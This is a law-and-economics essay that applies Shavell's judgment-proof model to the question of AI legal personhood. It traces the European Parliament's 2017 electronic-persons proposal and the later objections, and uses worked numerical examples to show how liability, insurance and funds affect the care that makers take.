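# Judgment-proof robots: the asset problem as an argument against AI legal personhood

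## Shavell's 1986 analysis of injurers who cannot pay

If the law made an AI system a person and held it liable for the harm it causes, the system might own nothing to pay with. Its victims would then go uncompensated, and the people who build and run it would have less reason to take care.

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as holding rights and duties. *Legal Personhood*, an introductory volume from Cambridge University Press, starts from two classical kinds, natural persons (human beings) and artificial persons (corporations), and counts AI systems among the emerging candidates. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems sort everything into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. AI systems are objects wherever lawmakers or courts have ruled, so when one causes harm, courts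 look for a person behind it, such as the manufacturer or the owner. A corporation, unlike a human being, exists only because a legal act created it. Its founders decide how much property to put into it, and the objection to AI persons depends on that choice.

Damages are the money that a court orders an injurer to pay. They belong mainly to tort law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains that tort law lets the victim of a wrong seek a remedy from the person who injured her. Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them deters carelessness. They do neither well if the injurer cannot pay.

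Economists and lawyers call such an injurer judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied the term to anyone who cannot pay the damages in full, though some people reserve it for defendants who own nothing. His definition also covers defendants with substantial assets. Damages from a nightclub fire can exceed the owner's wealth, and damages from an oil spill or a drug with bad side effects can exceed a large company's assets.

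### The model

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, reduced the problem to one decision-maker, an injurer who can lower the chance of an accident by taking care. Victims in the model can do nothing to protect themselves. It has four quantities:

- x, the injurer's care, measured by what it costs the injurer;
- p(x), the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, but by less and less;
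- L, the loss if an accident happens;
- y, the injurer's assets, which are smaller than L.

Efficient care is the level of x that minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus expected harm. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. An injurer able to pay L in full would therefore face this same sum and choose efficient care. A poorer injurer can lose no more than its assets, y, so if it is risk-neutral (it cares only about average outcomes), it minimises x + p(x)y instead. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Each dollar of care therefore saves the injurer less than it saves society, and the injurer takes too little care. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and it takes none once even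 the first dollar of care would reduce its expected payments by less than a dollar.

Injurers who cannot pay in full also engage in too much risky activity. Suppose an activity is worth b to the injurer. Society gains only if b exceeds x + p(x)L, but the injurer goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because its liability cannot exceed its assets.

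The negligence rule works better than strict liability when injurers cannot pay in full. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if its care fell below the legal standard, which Shavell sets at efficient care. Meeting that standard ends liability, whereas taking more care under strict liability only lowers the chance of having to pay. This stronger incentive leads some injurers to take efficient care even though they could not pay for the whole loss. Those who own very little still find it cheaper to be careless and risk what they have. The rule also does not discourage excessive activity by careful injurers, rich or poor, because they pay nothing for the accidents that happen anyway.

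Liability insurance could cover the gap between y and L, but poor injurers have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 fully insured against a $100,000 liability, 70 percent of the premium would cover losses that this person would never have borne. A risk-neutral injurer with assets below L therefore buys no insurance. A risk-averse injurer, who would pay extra to avoid a gamble, buys it only if their assets exceed a critical level. Under the negligence rule, nobody in the basic model buys insurance, because anyone willing to pay for it would do better to take due care and owe nothing.

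### A worked example

The figures in this example are this report's, not Shavell's. Suppose the risk of an accident is p(x) = 0.1·exp(−x/1000), where x is the dollars spent on care, and an accident causes a loss of L = $100,000. With no care the risk is 10%, and each additional $1,000 of care removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The efficient level of care is 1000·ln(10), about $2,303, which leaves a risk of 1%. Under strict liability, an injurer with assets y spends 1000·ln(y/10,000) on care if y is above $10,000, and nothing otherwise.

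| Assets | Care under strict liability | Accident risk under strict liability | Injurer's expected cost | Cost to society | Care under the negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 10% | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $0 | 10% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $1,099 | 3.3% | $2,099 | $4,432 | $1,099 |
| $36,800 | $1,303 | 2.7% | $2,303 | $4,020 | $2,303 |
| $100,000 | $2,303 | 1% | $3,303 | $3,303 | $2,303 |

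With only $30,000 to lose, the injurer spends less than half of what it should on care, and the risk is more than three times the efficient level. It will also take up any activity worth more than $2,099 to it, although the activity costs society $4,432. It will not buy insurance, because full cover at a fair price, from an insurer that could observe its care, would raise its total cost from $2,099 to $3,303.

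Under the negligence rule, an injurer who takes efficient care spends $2,303 and avoids liability. The injurer compares this with the cost of carelessness in the fourth column. The two costs are equal when the injurer's assets are about $36,800, little more than a third of the possible loss. Just below that asset level, spending on care drops abruptly to about $1,300.

The negligence rule's advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, observe that a careless defendant may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with due care. Carelessness then costs injurers less, because they pay only for the accidents that due care would have prevented. In a model like Shavell's, the negligence rule loses its whole advantage, and injurers take the same care as under strict liability. In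 the example, injurers would take efficient care only if they had at least $100,000 in assets.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also show that the kind of care matters. Shavell treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. If care costs money instead, spending on it leaves less for the victim to collect, and an injurer with moderate assets may take too much care. If care makes accidents less severe but not less likely, an injurer takes either efficient care or none, because it gains nothing by reducing a loss that will bankrupt it anyway. So care does not always rise smoothly with wealth. But in all of these versions, an injurer with almost no assets takes too little care under strict liability, and a robot without property would be in that position.

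### Remedies and their limits

Shavell considered a series of policies, found a weakness in each, and suspected that a combination would work best.

Compulsory liability insurance corrects excessive activity by making injurers pay for the full expected harm through their premiums. Its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe an injurer's precautions. If it can, it will charge careful injurers less, and they will take efficient care. Otherwise the premium is the same however the injurer behaves, and a fully covered injurer takes no care because it would lose nothing in an accident. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. In the example, compulsory full cover from an insurer that cannot observe care would raise the accident risk of the injurer with $30,000 from 3.3% to 10%.

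In 2001 Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, at premiums that reflected their finances and safety records. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that environmental outcomes among small firms improved substantially, and that most of the production these firms gave up moved to larger firms with better records. According to the American Economic Association's summary of that work, *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the change, large drillers did not change their behavior, and the small firms with the worst records left the market.

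Compulsory insurance worked less well for cars. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from the American states for 1970 to 1998 and found that insurance led to more road deaths. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured motorists by 2.4 percentage points, from 12.9%, and deaths rose by about 2% for each point of that reduction. The contrast with drilling fits Shavell's theory, because an insurer can check a driller's record more easily than it can watch how a motorist drives, but drilling and driving differ in many other ways.

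A minimum asset requirement excludes anyone who owns less than a set sum, even people who could pay for the harm they should be expected to cause. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected loss is about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an operator able and willing to cover that expected loss.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, worked out the trade-off and concluded that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. In one example, an accident costs 100 and happens with a probability of 10%, whatever care people take. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15. Since the expected harm is 10, only those who gain 15 should take part. The best asset requirement is 50, because anyone with less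 expects to pay less than 5 and would take part even for the small gain. But this requirement also excludes people who would gain 15 but own less than 50. Compulsory full insurance would cost each participant 10, so people who gain 5 would stay out, while those who gain 15 could take part if they owned at least 10.

More generally, Shavell proved that a well-chosen insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they cannot, either may be better. Even partial cover can then weaken care, because paying the premium leaves the injurer with less to lose. A person with $200,000 who faces a liability of $1 million and pays a premium of $30,000 has only $170,000 left to lose. Insurance can also exclude people. In the worked example, a fair premium for an efficiently careful injurer is $1,000, so someone with less than that could not buy full cover.

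Another approach is to extend liability to people connected with the injurer. The law may hold an employer liable for its employees, or a court may pierce the corporate veil and hold a company's shareholders liable for its debts. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that these parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Companies seem to respond to this kind of liability. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2019) compared plants in areas where parents gained protection from the ruling with plants in areas where they already had it. Over the next five years, ground emissions at the newly protected plants rose by about 5% to 9% relative to the others, and measures to cut pollution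 in the production process fell by about 15% to 17%. The change was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, which were the most likely to leave cleanup costs unpaid. The study did not cover robots, but it is directly relevant to robots with owners because it measures how a controlling party behaves when it has less to lose.

In the 2005 article, Shavell notes that extended liability does not directly improve care if the additional party cannot observe what the injurer does, and that such parties may reduce their own capital to avoid liability.

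Direct safety regulation does not depend on the injurer's wealth, provided that the authorities can make compliance a condition of taking part in the activity. But its effectiveness depends on what the regulator knows, and an injurer that follows the rules still pays nothing for any remaining harm, so it may engage in the activity too much. Criminal penalties, especially prison, can deter people who have no money to lose, but they are expensive for society to impose.

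Compensation funds are meant to compensate victims. In New Jersey, for example, car insurers contributed to a fund for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Victims can also insure themselves, and Shavell thought that well-informed ones would. He suggested that where compulsory insurance would make injurers less careful, requiring victims to carry more insurance of their own might be the better way to compensate them.

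### A robot as the injurer

Shavell wrote about people and firms. Later authors, notably the legal economist Mitja Kovač, applied the model to AI. A robot with legal personhood but no assets would create two problems that need separate treatment. The compensation problem is that the victim goes unpaid. The deterrence problem arises earlier, when somebody takes too little care because they will pay little for any harm that results.

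A policy can solve one of these problems without solving the other. A compensation fund pays the victim without giving anyone a new reason to be careful. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell 2020) proposes a form of strict liability for a world of driverless cars in which damages would go to the state rather than to victims, in order to reduce accidents. Shavell had already doubted that lawsuits are a good way to compensate victims. The 2005 article cites a survey in which only 42% of what American defendants paid reached the people they had injured, with lawyers taking much of the rest.

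The deterrence analysis is harder to apply to robots. In the 1986 model, the party that owns the assets, y, also chooses the level of care, x. A robot with legal personhood would own the assets and owe the damages, but its maker and operator would decide how much to spend on design, testing, maintenance and supervision. Taking the robot's money would not make it more careful unless someone had built it to protect its bank balance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) remarks that nobody can put an AI system in jail, so prison is no substitute for a fine. Deterrence therefore depends on how much the maker or operator stands to lose when the robot loses in court.

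That amount depends on who else is liable. If the maker is liable alongside the robot, y is still the maker's own wealth, and its incentive to take care is much the same as before. If only the robot is liable, y is the capital the maker placed in it, because the maker can lose nothing more. In the worked example, a manufacturer worth billions that placed $30,000 in a robot would spend $1,099 on care, the same as a person whose entire wealth was $30,000. If it placed no capital in the robot, it would spend nothing on care. The 1986 model takes assets as given, but real firms can sometimes shield theirs, so the manufacturer would also have a reason to keep that capital low. Alexander and colleagues describe this situation when they warn that AI persons without assets of their own would be "effectively judgment-proof" and that the incentive to make AI safe could disappear.

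The warning applies most strongly to harm suffered by strangers, such as pedestrians, because they cannot influence the maker as buyers can. If a robot mainly endangers its buyers and they know the risk, they will pay less for a dangerous model, which gives the maker a commercial reason to improve it. Shavell makes this point about firms in general.

Roman law offers a precedent for tying liability to a fund. Slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give a slave a fund to manage, the *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that, for business connected with the fund, creditors could recover from the master only up to the fund's value. If the slave had acted on the master's direct orders, the master was liable in full. If a robot were a legal person and its maker owed nothing beyond the robot's capital, the maker's liability would be limited even for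 acts it had ordered.

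## The European Parliament's electronic persons and the first objections, 1992 to 2018

### Insurance in place of assets

Six years after Shavell's article, the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered how an AI system could pay for harm it had done. His *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for another person's benefit. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) used Solum's article as the starting point for its literature review.

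As they recount it, Solum imagined a computer program that at first only advises a human trustee on investments. When the program begins to outperform the trustee, the person setting up the trust orders the trustee to follow its advice. In the last stage, that person does without a human trustee, either to save money or because a human might embezzle. One objection to recognising the program as the trustee was that a careless trustee must compensate the trust, which a program could not do.

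Solum answered that legal personhood could work for ordinary civil liability to the extent that the program could insure against it. He found it hard to imagine holding a program liable for crimes or deliberate civil wrongs. But he also saw less need to deter a program with punishment, because its designers could make it incapable of stealing.

A trustee is an easy case, though, because trustees usually earn fees that could cover the premiums, and whoever sets up the trust can insist on insurance beforehand. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no chance to insist on insurance. Solum's point about deterrence also applies better to theft than to carelessness. A program that cannot steal may still invest badly, and how well it invests depends on its developers' effort. Insurance would encourage that effort only if the insurer could judge the program's quality.

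Koops and colleagues were mainly concerned with what they called an accountability gap. Software agents and robots operate increasingly far from the people who use them, while the law still requires victims to find a person behind the machine. If a program adapts to its surroundings and becomes unpredictable, it is unclear whether its programmer, its seller or its user should answer for it. They outlined a strategy of extending existing law in the short term, introducing limited personhood with strict liability in the medium term, and granting full personhood only in the long term.

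They also pointed out that legal systems protect people who deal with companies by requiring public registration and, in most cases, a minimum amount of capital. So insurance and starting capital were both in the literature as possible sources of money for an artificial person seven years before the European Parliament took up the idea.

### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015. Its work led to *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution that the full Parliament passed on 16 February 2017. The resolution asks the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) explained that the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to give reasons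 if it refused.

The European Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the Polish edition of its official minutes for 16 February 2017, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary on the Parliament's legislative website, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, repeats them, but these figures come from a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a sentence about strict liability.

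The clause on electronic persons came much closer to defeat. Two identical amendments to delete it failed by 285 votes to 313, with 20 abstentions, and would have passed if fifteen members had switched sides. Opposition to the clause crossed party lines. Parltrack lists twelve German Greens and eighteen Polish conservatives in favour of deletion, while German members of the centre-right European People's Party backed deletion by 16 to 12.

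Parliament gave its reasons in the recitals, the "whereas" clauses at the start of the resolution. Under existing law, a robot itself cannot be held liable (recital AD). A victim can recover damages if the harm can be traced to a particular person, such as the manufacturer or user, who could have foreseen and avoided it. Manufacturers, operators, owners and users could also face strict liability. A victim can claim under EU product liability law too, but must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them (recital AH).

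Parliament thought these rules would be insufficient for robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably (recital AI). If such a robot took its own decisions, the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible" for paying compensation (recital AF).

This supposed gap is narrower than it looks, because strict liability does not require foresight. A robot's unpredictability makes negligence hard to prove, but a law could make the registered owner strictly liable for whatever the robot does, and the victim would then know whom to sue. The resolution contains most of the elements of such a law. Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots (paragraph 2) and noted that strict liability requires proof only of damage and a causal link (paragraph 54). The recitals address who is responsible, but not whether that party can pay. A victim could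 sue an electronic person and still might not recover any money.

An earlier draft called the ordinary liability rules insufficient and sought new ones that would make a machine partly or entirely responsible for its acts. In the final version of recital AB, Parliament only asked whether the ordinary rules were sufficient.

Parliament said that once the responsible parties were known, their liability should reflect the instructions they had given the robot and how autonomous it was. The longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot "at least at the present stage" (paragraph 56). The minutes show that members voted separately on those six words and kept them, which left room for a different answer later.

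### Where the money would come from

In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when assessing the impact of a future law, and listed six.

| Option | What the Commission should consider | Who or what would provide the money |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot | Producers or owners, through premiums |
| (b) | A compensation fund that does more than cover uninsured damage | The fund |
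| (c) | Limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users | Their contributions to a fund, or insurance they buy jointly |
| (d) | One general fund, or a separate fund for each category of robot | A one-off fee when a robot goes on the market, or regular contributions |
| (e) | A public register linking each robot to its fund | The contributors listed in the register |
| (f) | The status of electronic persons for the most sophisticated autonomous robots | Not stated |

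Under option (f), electronic persons would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament did not say what assets they would own, who would provide them or how much would be enough. It also did not make the status conditional on insurance or membership of a fund.

The options were not mutually exclusive, so the Commission could have combined electronic personhood with compulsory insurance and a fund. A robot with a registration number and a fund behind it would not be judgment-proof, at least until the damages it owed exceeded the fund and any insurance. But the insurance and the fund could compensate the victim without making the robot a person, so personhood would add only a defendant.

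Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personhood "in the long run", but to legislate for insurance and a fund. An annex to the resolution sets out what the requested directive should contain. It lists compulsory insurance, which producers could be required to buy for their robots, and a fund for damage that no insurance covers, but does not mention electronic persons.

Options (c) and (e) allow limits on liability, which is consistent with paragraph 52. There Parliament said that a future law should not restrict a victim's damages solely because a non-human agent caused the harm. That rule does not cover damage to property, and option (e) refers to limits only for that kind of damage.

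Option (c) is harder to reconcile with paragraph 52, because it does not distinguish between property damage and personal injury. A manufacturer that contributed to a fund could have limited liability even if its robot killed someone. Suppose the damages were €3 million and the manufacturer's liability stopped at €1 million. If the fund paid the other €2 million, the victim's family would receive full damages and paragraph 52 would be satisfied. If the fund had a ceiling of its own, the family might lose part of the award. Even then, the manufacturer's limit might satisfy the wording of paragraph 52, because a lawyer could argue that it was a reward for contributing to the fund and so did not exist *solely* because a robot had caused the harm.

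Even if the fund paid every victim in full, option (c) could weaken deterrence. A manufacturer that pays a one-off fee when it sells a robot, and owes nothing more, saves nothing by preventing an accident. In the worked example from Shavell's model, a manufacturer that could lose $30,000 of capital in a robot spent $1,099 on care, but it would spend nothing if it had instead paid the $30,000 as a non-refundable fee. Regular contributions could restore the incentive if they rose after accidents or fell when the manufacturer took better precautions, but Parliament did not specify this.

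Paragraph 52 would not protect the victim of an electronic person either. A court could award full damages against the robot, as the paragraph requires, and the victim could still collect nothing.

### Liability shields and empty accounts

Later in 2017, three scholars working in computer science and law published a detailed case against electronic persons. They started from the premise that a legal system can grant legal personhood to anything if doing so serves the system's purposes, and can grant some rights and duties without others. But a duty does little for a victim if nobody can enforce it. The United Nations, for example, has had recognised legal personality since the 1940s, yet there is still no reliable procedure for suing it. The scholars therefore asked how a victim would enforce a robot's duties, and identified two dangers.

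The first was that people would use robots as liability shields. If the robot alone were responsible, its makers or users could have it do legally risky things and avoid the consequences. The authors expected people to design robots for this purpose. Shavell's model predicts this excess of risky activity.

The usual legal response to such a shield is to pierce the veil. The paper illustrates how this can fail with the example of the International Tin Council, which a group of states created by treaty and used to try to corner the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed.

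Its creditors then tried to recover the money from the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected their claims because they had made their contracts with the Council, not with its members, and the judges found no rule in English or international law that would make the members pay. Earlier cases offered little guidance because the Council was an unusual kind of legal person. The authors feared that courts would face the same difficulty with electronic persons. They added that even where the law clearly allows courts to pierce the veil, judges do so cautiously and only in exceptional cases.

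The case shows that a legal person can owe large debts while its wealthy founders owe nothing, but not that this would have to happen with robots. The House of Lords had no rule making the member states liable, but a legislature creating electronic persons could write one, for instance by making manufacturers liable for whatever the robot could not pay. The comparison also understates the problem in one respect. The Council's creditors had chosen to deal with it and could have asked the member states for guarantees first, while someone injured by a robot in the street would have no such opportunity.

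The second danger was that robots might violate people's rights with nobody behind them to hold responsible. A company always has people who run it, but an advanced robot might operate without human direction once released. Piercing the veil would then be difficult, because it depends on finding someone who controls the legal person. This is less of an obstacle to deterrence, because somebody designed the robot, tested it and decided to release it, and a law could make that party liable.

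If nobody else is liable, compensation has to come from the robot's own money. "Of, for, and by the people: the legal lacuna of synthetic persons" (2017) found it unclear how a robot would acquire or hold assets, but accepted that the law could allow it to own property or have a bank account, and could require its creators to put in some money at the start. The paper objected that money can leave an account as easily as it enters, and that once the account was empty, the robot would no longer be answerable in any practical sense. A person who cannot pay may still apologise or go to prison, but the paper considered such alternatives unavailable, unsatisfying or ineffective for robots.

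They cited a 1985 article by Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two leading figures in the economic analysis of law, for its remarks on how rarely courts pierce the corporate veil, but they did not cite Shavell. They reached the problem of the insolvent robot through company law and international law, and did not model how much care a maker would take.

### Would a protected fund be enough?

The objection about empty accounts is strong against a single deposit that the robot or its owner can spend freely, but weaker against a protected fund that can pay only victims. Such a fund would prevent losses from ordinary spending, fraud or withdrawals by the owner.

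The fund could still run out. One accident might cost more than the fund contains, or paying the first victim might leave nothing for the second. An empty fund also weakens deterrence. Suppose a maker has $100,000 at stake in the robot, the whole sum goes to the first victim, and the maker need not replace it. In the worked example, the maker would then stop spending on care, and the accident risk would rise from 1% to 10%. The real increase would probably be smaller, since some precautions are built into the robot, but spending on maintenance and supervision could stop.

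The law could deal with this by requiring the owner to refill the fund before the robot operates again. Continuing liability insurance would have much the same effect, because the insurer would pay each new claim up to the policy limit. The robot would have to stop operating if the cover lapsed, and a general fund could pay when someone ran a robot illegally without insurance. The three scholars did not examine these measures when they discussed solvency, although Parliament had listed both insurance and funds in the paragraph they were criticising.

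Insurance therefore answers most of the objection about compensation, but it does not cover losses above the policy limit. Its effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe and whether the maker pays the premiums. Both arrangements rely on someone other than the robot to keep providing money. If the law has to identify that person anyway, it could hold them directly liable.

### Objections that did not depend on the robot's assets

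The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups and advises the EU institutions, had already opposed any form of legal status for robots in its opinion on AI of 31 May 2017. It saw a risk of moral hazard, arguing that liability law helps prevent harm by correcting people's behaviour and that this effect could disappear if liability passed from the maker to the robot. It also warned that people could abuse the new status.

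The Committee's argument is about deterrence, so it depends on whether the maker bears the cost of accidents, not on what the robot owns. If taxpayers gave every robot enough money to compensate all its victims, the robots would not be judgment-proof, but their makers would still have no liability to avoid by taking care.

The Committee also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. This overstates the difference. Directors can be personally liable for some wrongs, but limited liability means that shareholders normally do not have to pay the company's debts. Better evidence for the Committee's position is Akey and Appel's American pollution study, which found that plants released more pollution after their parent companies gained protection from liability.

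In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood. They disputed the claim that it would be impossible to prove who was liable for damage by self-learning robots. They said it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and was influenced too much by science fiction. The technical part of this argument is weaker now that AI systems are far more capable, but the legal part holds up better. Under strict liability, the law can make a specific person liable however capable the machine is.

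The signatories then rejected three models for a robot's legal status. They objected that a robot modelled on a human being would acquire human rights, and that a company needs people to represent and direct it. A trust would still need a human trustee to manage the robot in the last resort, whereas in Solum's thought experiment the AI was the trustee.

None of these objections depends on whether the robot can pay. A robot with a large fund would raise the same concerns about human rights, and it would still lack the human representatives that the signatories thought a legal person needed.

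## Official rejection and the economists' case, 2019 to 2022

### A robot with too little money, or with enough

In May 2018, a month after the open letter, the European Commission appointed independent experts to advise it on liability for new technologies. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies published its findings on AI in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). Its sixteen members concluded that liability law did not need electronic persons and, unlike the signatories of the letter, gave a financial reason.

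They accepted that a legal person can have far fewer rights than a human being or a company. In theory, the law could give a robot duties and nothing else. But damages are paid from property, so suing a legal person without assets would be useless.

An electronic person would therefore need funds of its own, and the group saw two drawbacks. First, the fund would in effect cap liability. From experience with companies, the group expected that victims whose losses exceeded the fund would try to reach the people behind the robot by "piercing the electronic veil". Second, the robot would have to be able to acquire property, so lawmakers would need to decide which transactions it could enter into and how.

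The group illustrated the problem with a fully autonomous car liable in place of its operator. Victims would receive money only if somebody insured the car or gave it assets, and it was unclear who would do either. If the car had too little to cover their claims, victims would turn to whoever benefited from its operation. If it had enough to pay them what they would have received under existing law and insurance, its legal personality would be "a mere formality".

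This reasoning works for compensation but leaves out part of the deterrence problem. Legal personality is a formality only if the same people end up paying. Otherwise, victims could receive the same compensation while the operator had no reason to take care, as with robots funded by taxpayers.

Liability caps are not unique to electronic persons either. The group noted that strict liability statutes often contain them, and thought they could help make new risks insurable. But a legislature sets a statutory cap and can raise it, whereas a robot's cap might depend on how much its founder chose to put into it.

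Instead of electronic persons, the group recommended strict liability for operators of technology that could cause significant harm in public spaces. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the activity. An autonomous car might have two operators, the owner who chooses the destination and the company that keeps updating the software. The one with more control would be liable. Producers would also be strictly liable for defects, including those that arise after sale from updates under their control.

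### A defendant who is easy to find

The European Parliament, which had raised the idea of electronic persons in 2017, adopted three resolutions on AI in October 2020, two of which rejected legal personality for AI. According to Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), harm involving AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Parliament still thought it might be impossible to trace a harmful act to a particular human decision. But it no longer saw this as a reason to consider a new kind of person, because the law could hold liable everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

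Parliament's case against legal personality did not mention what a robot would own, but another of its proposals bears on defendants who cannot pay. Parliament wanted all operators to be jointly and severally liable, whereas the Expert Group would have held liable the one with more control. Under Parliament's rule, a victim could recover the whole loss from any operator, even if another were bankrupt, and the operator who paid could claim shares from the others.

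The European Parliament (2020) adopted the other resolution, on intellectual property, by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. In it, Parliament objected that legal personality for AI would weaken the incentives of human creators. This objection concerns the ownership of works and has no bearing on accidents.

*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, first published on the European Law Blog, criticised both refusals and argued that personality would strengthen liability. AI products depend on contracts between many firms in several countries, so an ordinary user would need expensive lawyers and technical experts to work out whom to sue. A "digital person" would give that user one identifiable, local defendant. The draft regulation attached to the liability resolution included a recital stating that any change to the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality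 nor human conscience. The article objected that companies have no conscience either, yet the law treats them as persons.

The point about conscience is sound, but the one about finding a defendant is weaker, because joint and several liability already lets a victim sue whichever operator is easiest to reach. A local defendant with no money is also of little use, and the article did not explain where a digital person's assets would come from. It conceded that people might use personality to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and suggested withdrawing the option in such cases. That is a large exception, since self-driving cars are a standard example of machines that could injure strangers.

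### Money as a condition of personhood

A legislature could instead require the money to be in place before it grants an AI legal personhood. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt considered this possibility in *Legal Personhood for AI?* (2020), a chapter of a law textbook for computer scientists. She had also co-written the 2010 article on the accountability gap.

The chapter starts from the Latin word *persona*, a mask, which lets its wearer play a role without being identified with it. Legal personhood likewise lets an entity own property, make contracts and answer for damage, while preventing the law from equating a human being with their legal status. A robot has no private self to protect, so if the law let its maker or user hide behind it, the protection would benefit them instead.

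Hildebrandt treats personhood as artificial but real, like an artificial lake. The law can give it to any entity, so the nature of AI does not settle whether AI should have it, although criminal liability and constitutional rights seem to call for some self-awareness. The choice is political, and a legislature should ask which problems personhood would solve, leave unsolved and create.

Legal personhood might solve one problem that had worried Parliament in 2017, the unforeseeable behaviour of AI systems. If the user was not negligent, the victim might benefit from a claim against the system itself. Hildebrandt suggests that the law could register such systems as legal persons on condition that they have access to funds to compensate victims. It could even ban systems prone to cause harm unless they are certified, registered and either insured or sufficiently funded.

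Parliament's 2017 resolution had no such condition. Hildebrandt quotes the clause on electronic persons as it appeared in point 31 of the 2016 draft, which gave robots "specific rights and obligations". The adopted version, paragraph 59(f), refers only to their responsibility for damage.

Hildebrandt also describes a simpler solution, which is to keep treating the system as a tool and make its user strictly liable. In the chapter, she repeats the warning that developers and users could hide behind personhood and take more risks, but she does not use Shavell's model or argue that AI persons would be judgment-proof.

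In *Liability for robots I*, the economists Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi (2021) pointed out that the threat of liability does not deter a robot, because it has no freedom or wealth of its own to lose. They suggested that the law could require a bond or an escrow account (money held by a third party) for robots likely to injure strangers. A small share of a robot's earnings could go into its fund, and the manufacturer or operator could be liable for claims that exceed the fund. They thought this arrangement might not require legal personhood.

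Making the manufacturer liable for any damages the robot's fund cannot cover would do the most to preserve deterrence, because the manufacturer would then gain nothing by keeping the fund small.

Guerra and colleagues also raised the more ambitious possibility that investors could own robots as they own companies. Safer robots would then earn higher profits and attract more capital. This would work only if the investors bore the cost of accidents. If they had limited liability and had put in little capital, they could still profit from a dangerous robot, because its victims would bear most of the losses.

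### When the developer cannot pay

Refusing to make AI systems legal persons leaves liability with developers, operators and owners, who may also be unable to pay. This problem is central to the work of Mitja Kovač, an economist at the University of Ljubljana. Kovač used Shavell's term in the title of *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (Kovač, 2021) applied it to the existing legal persons who work with AI.

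Kovač was concerned with AI that develops in ways its designers did not intend. If the resulting harm exceeds what the people behind the system own, tort law may fail both to deter them and to compensate the victims.

In the worked example from Shavell's model, refusing robots personhood reduces the accident risk but leaves it above the efficient level. Suppose a robot's developer owns $20,000 and an accident would cost $100,000. If the robot is a legal person without assets and the developer owes nothing, the developer spends nothing on care and the accident risk is 10%. If the robot is not a person and the developer is strictly liable, the developer spends $693 on care and the risk falls to 5%. The efficient risk is 1%, and a victim would still recover only a fifth of the loss.

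A developer with $100,000 or more would take efficient care in this example. Refusing personhood therefore does the most good when the people behind the robot are rich, and less when the developer is a start-up or a subsidiary with little capital. If an AI system could cause a disaster costing more than any company owns, even the largest developers would be judgment-proof.

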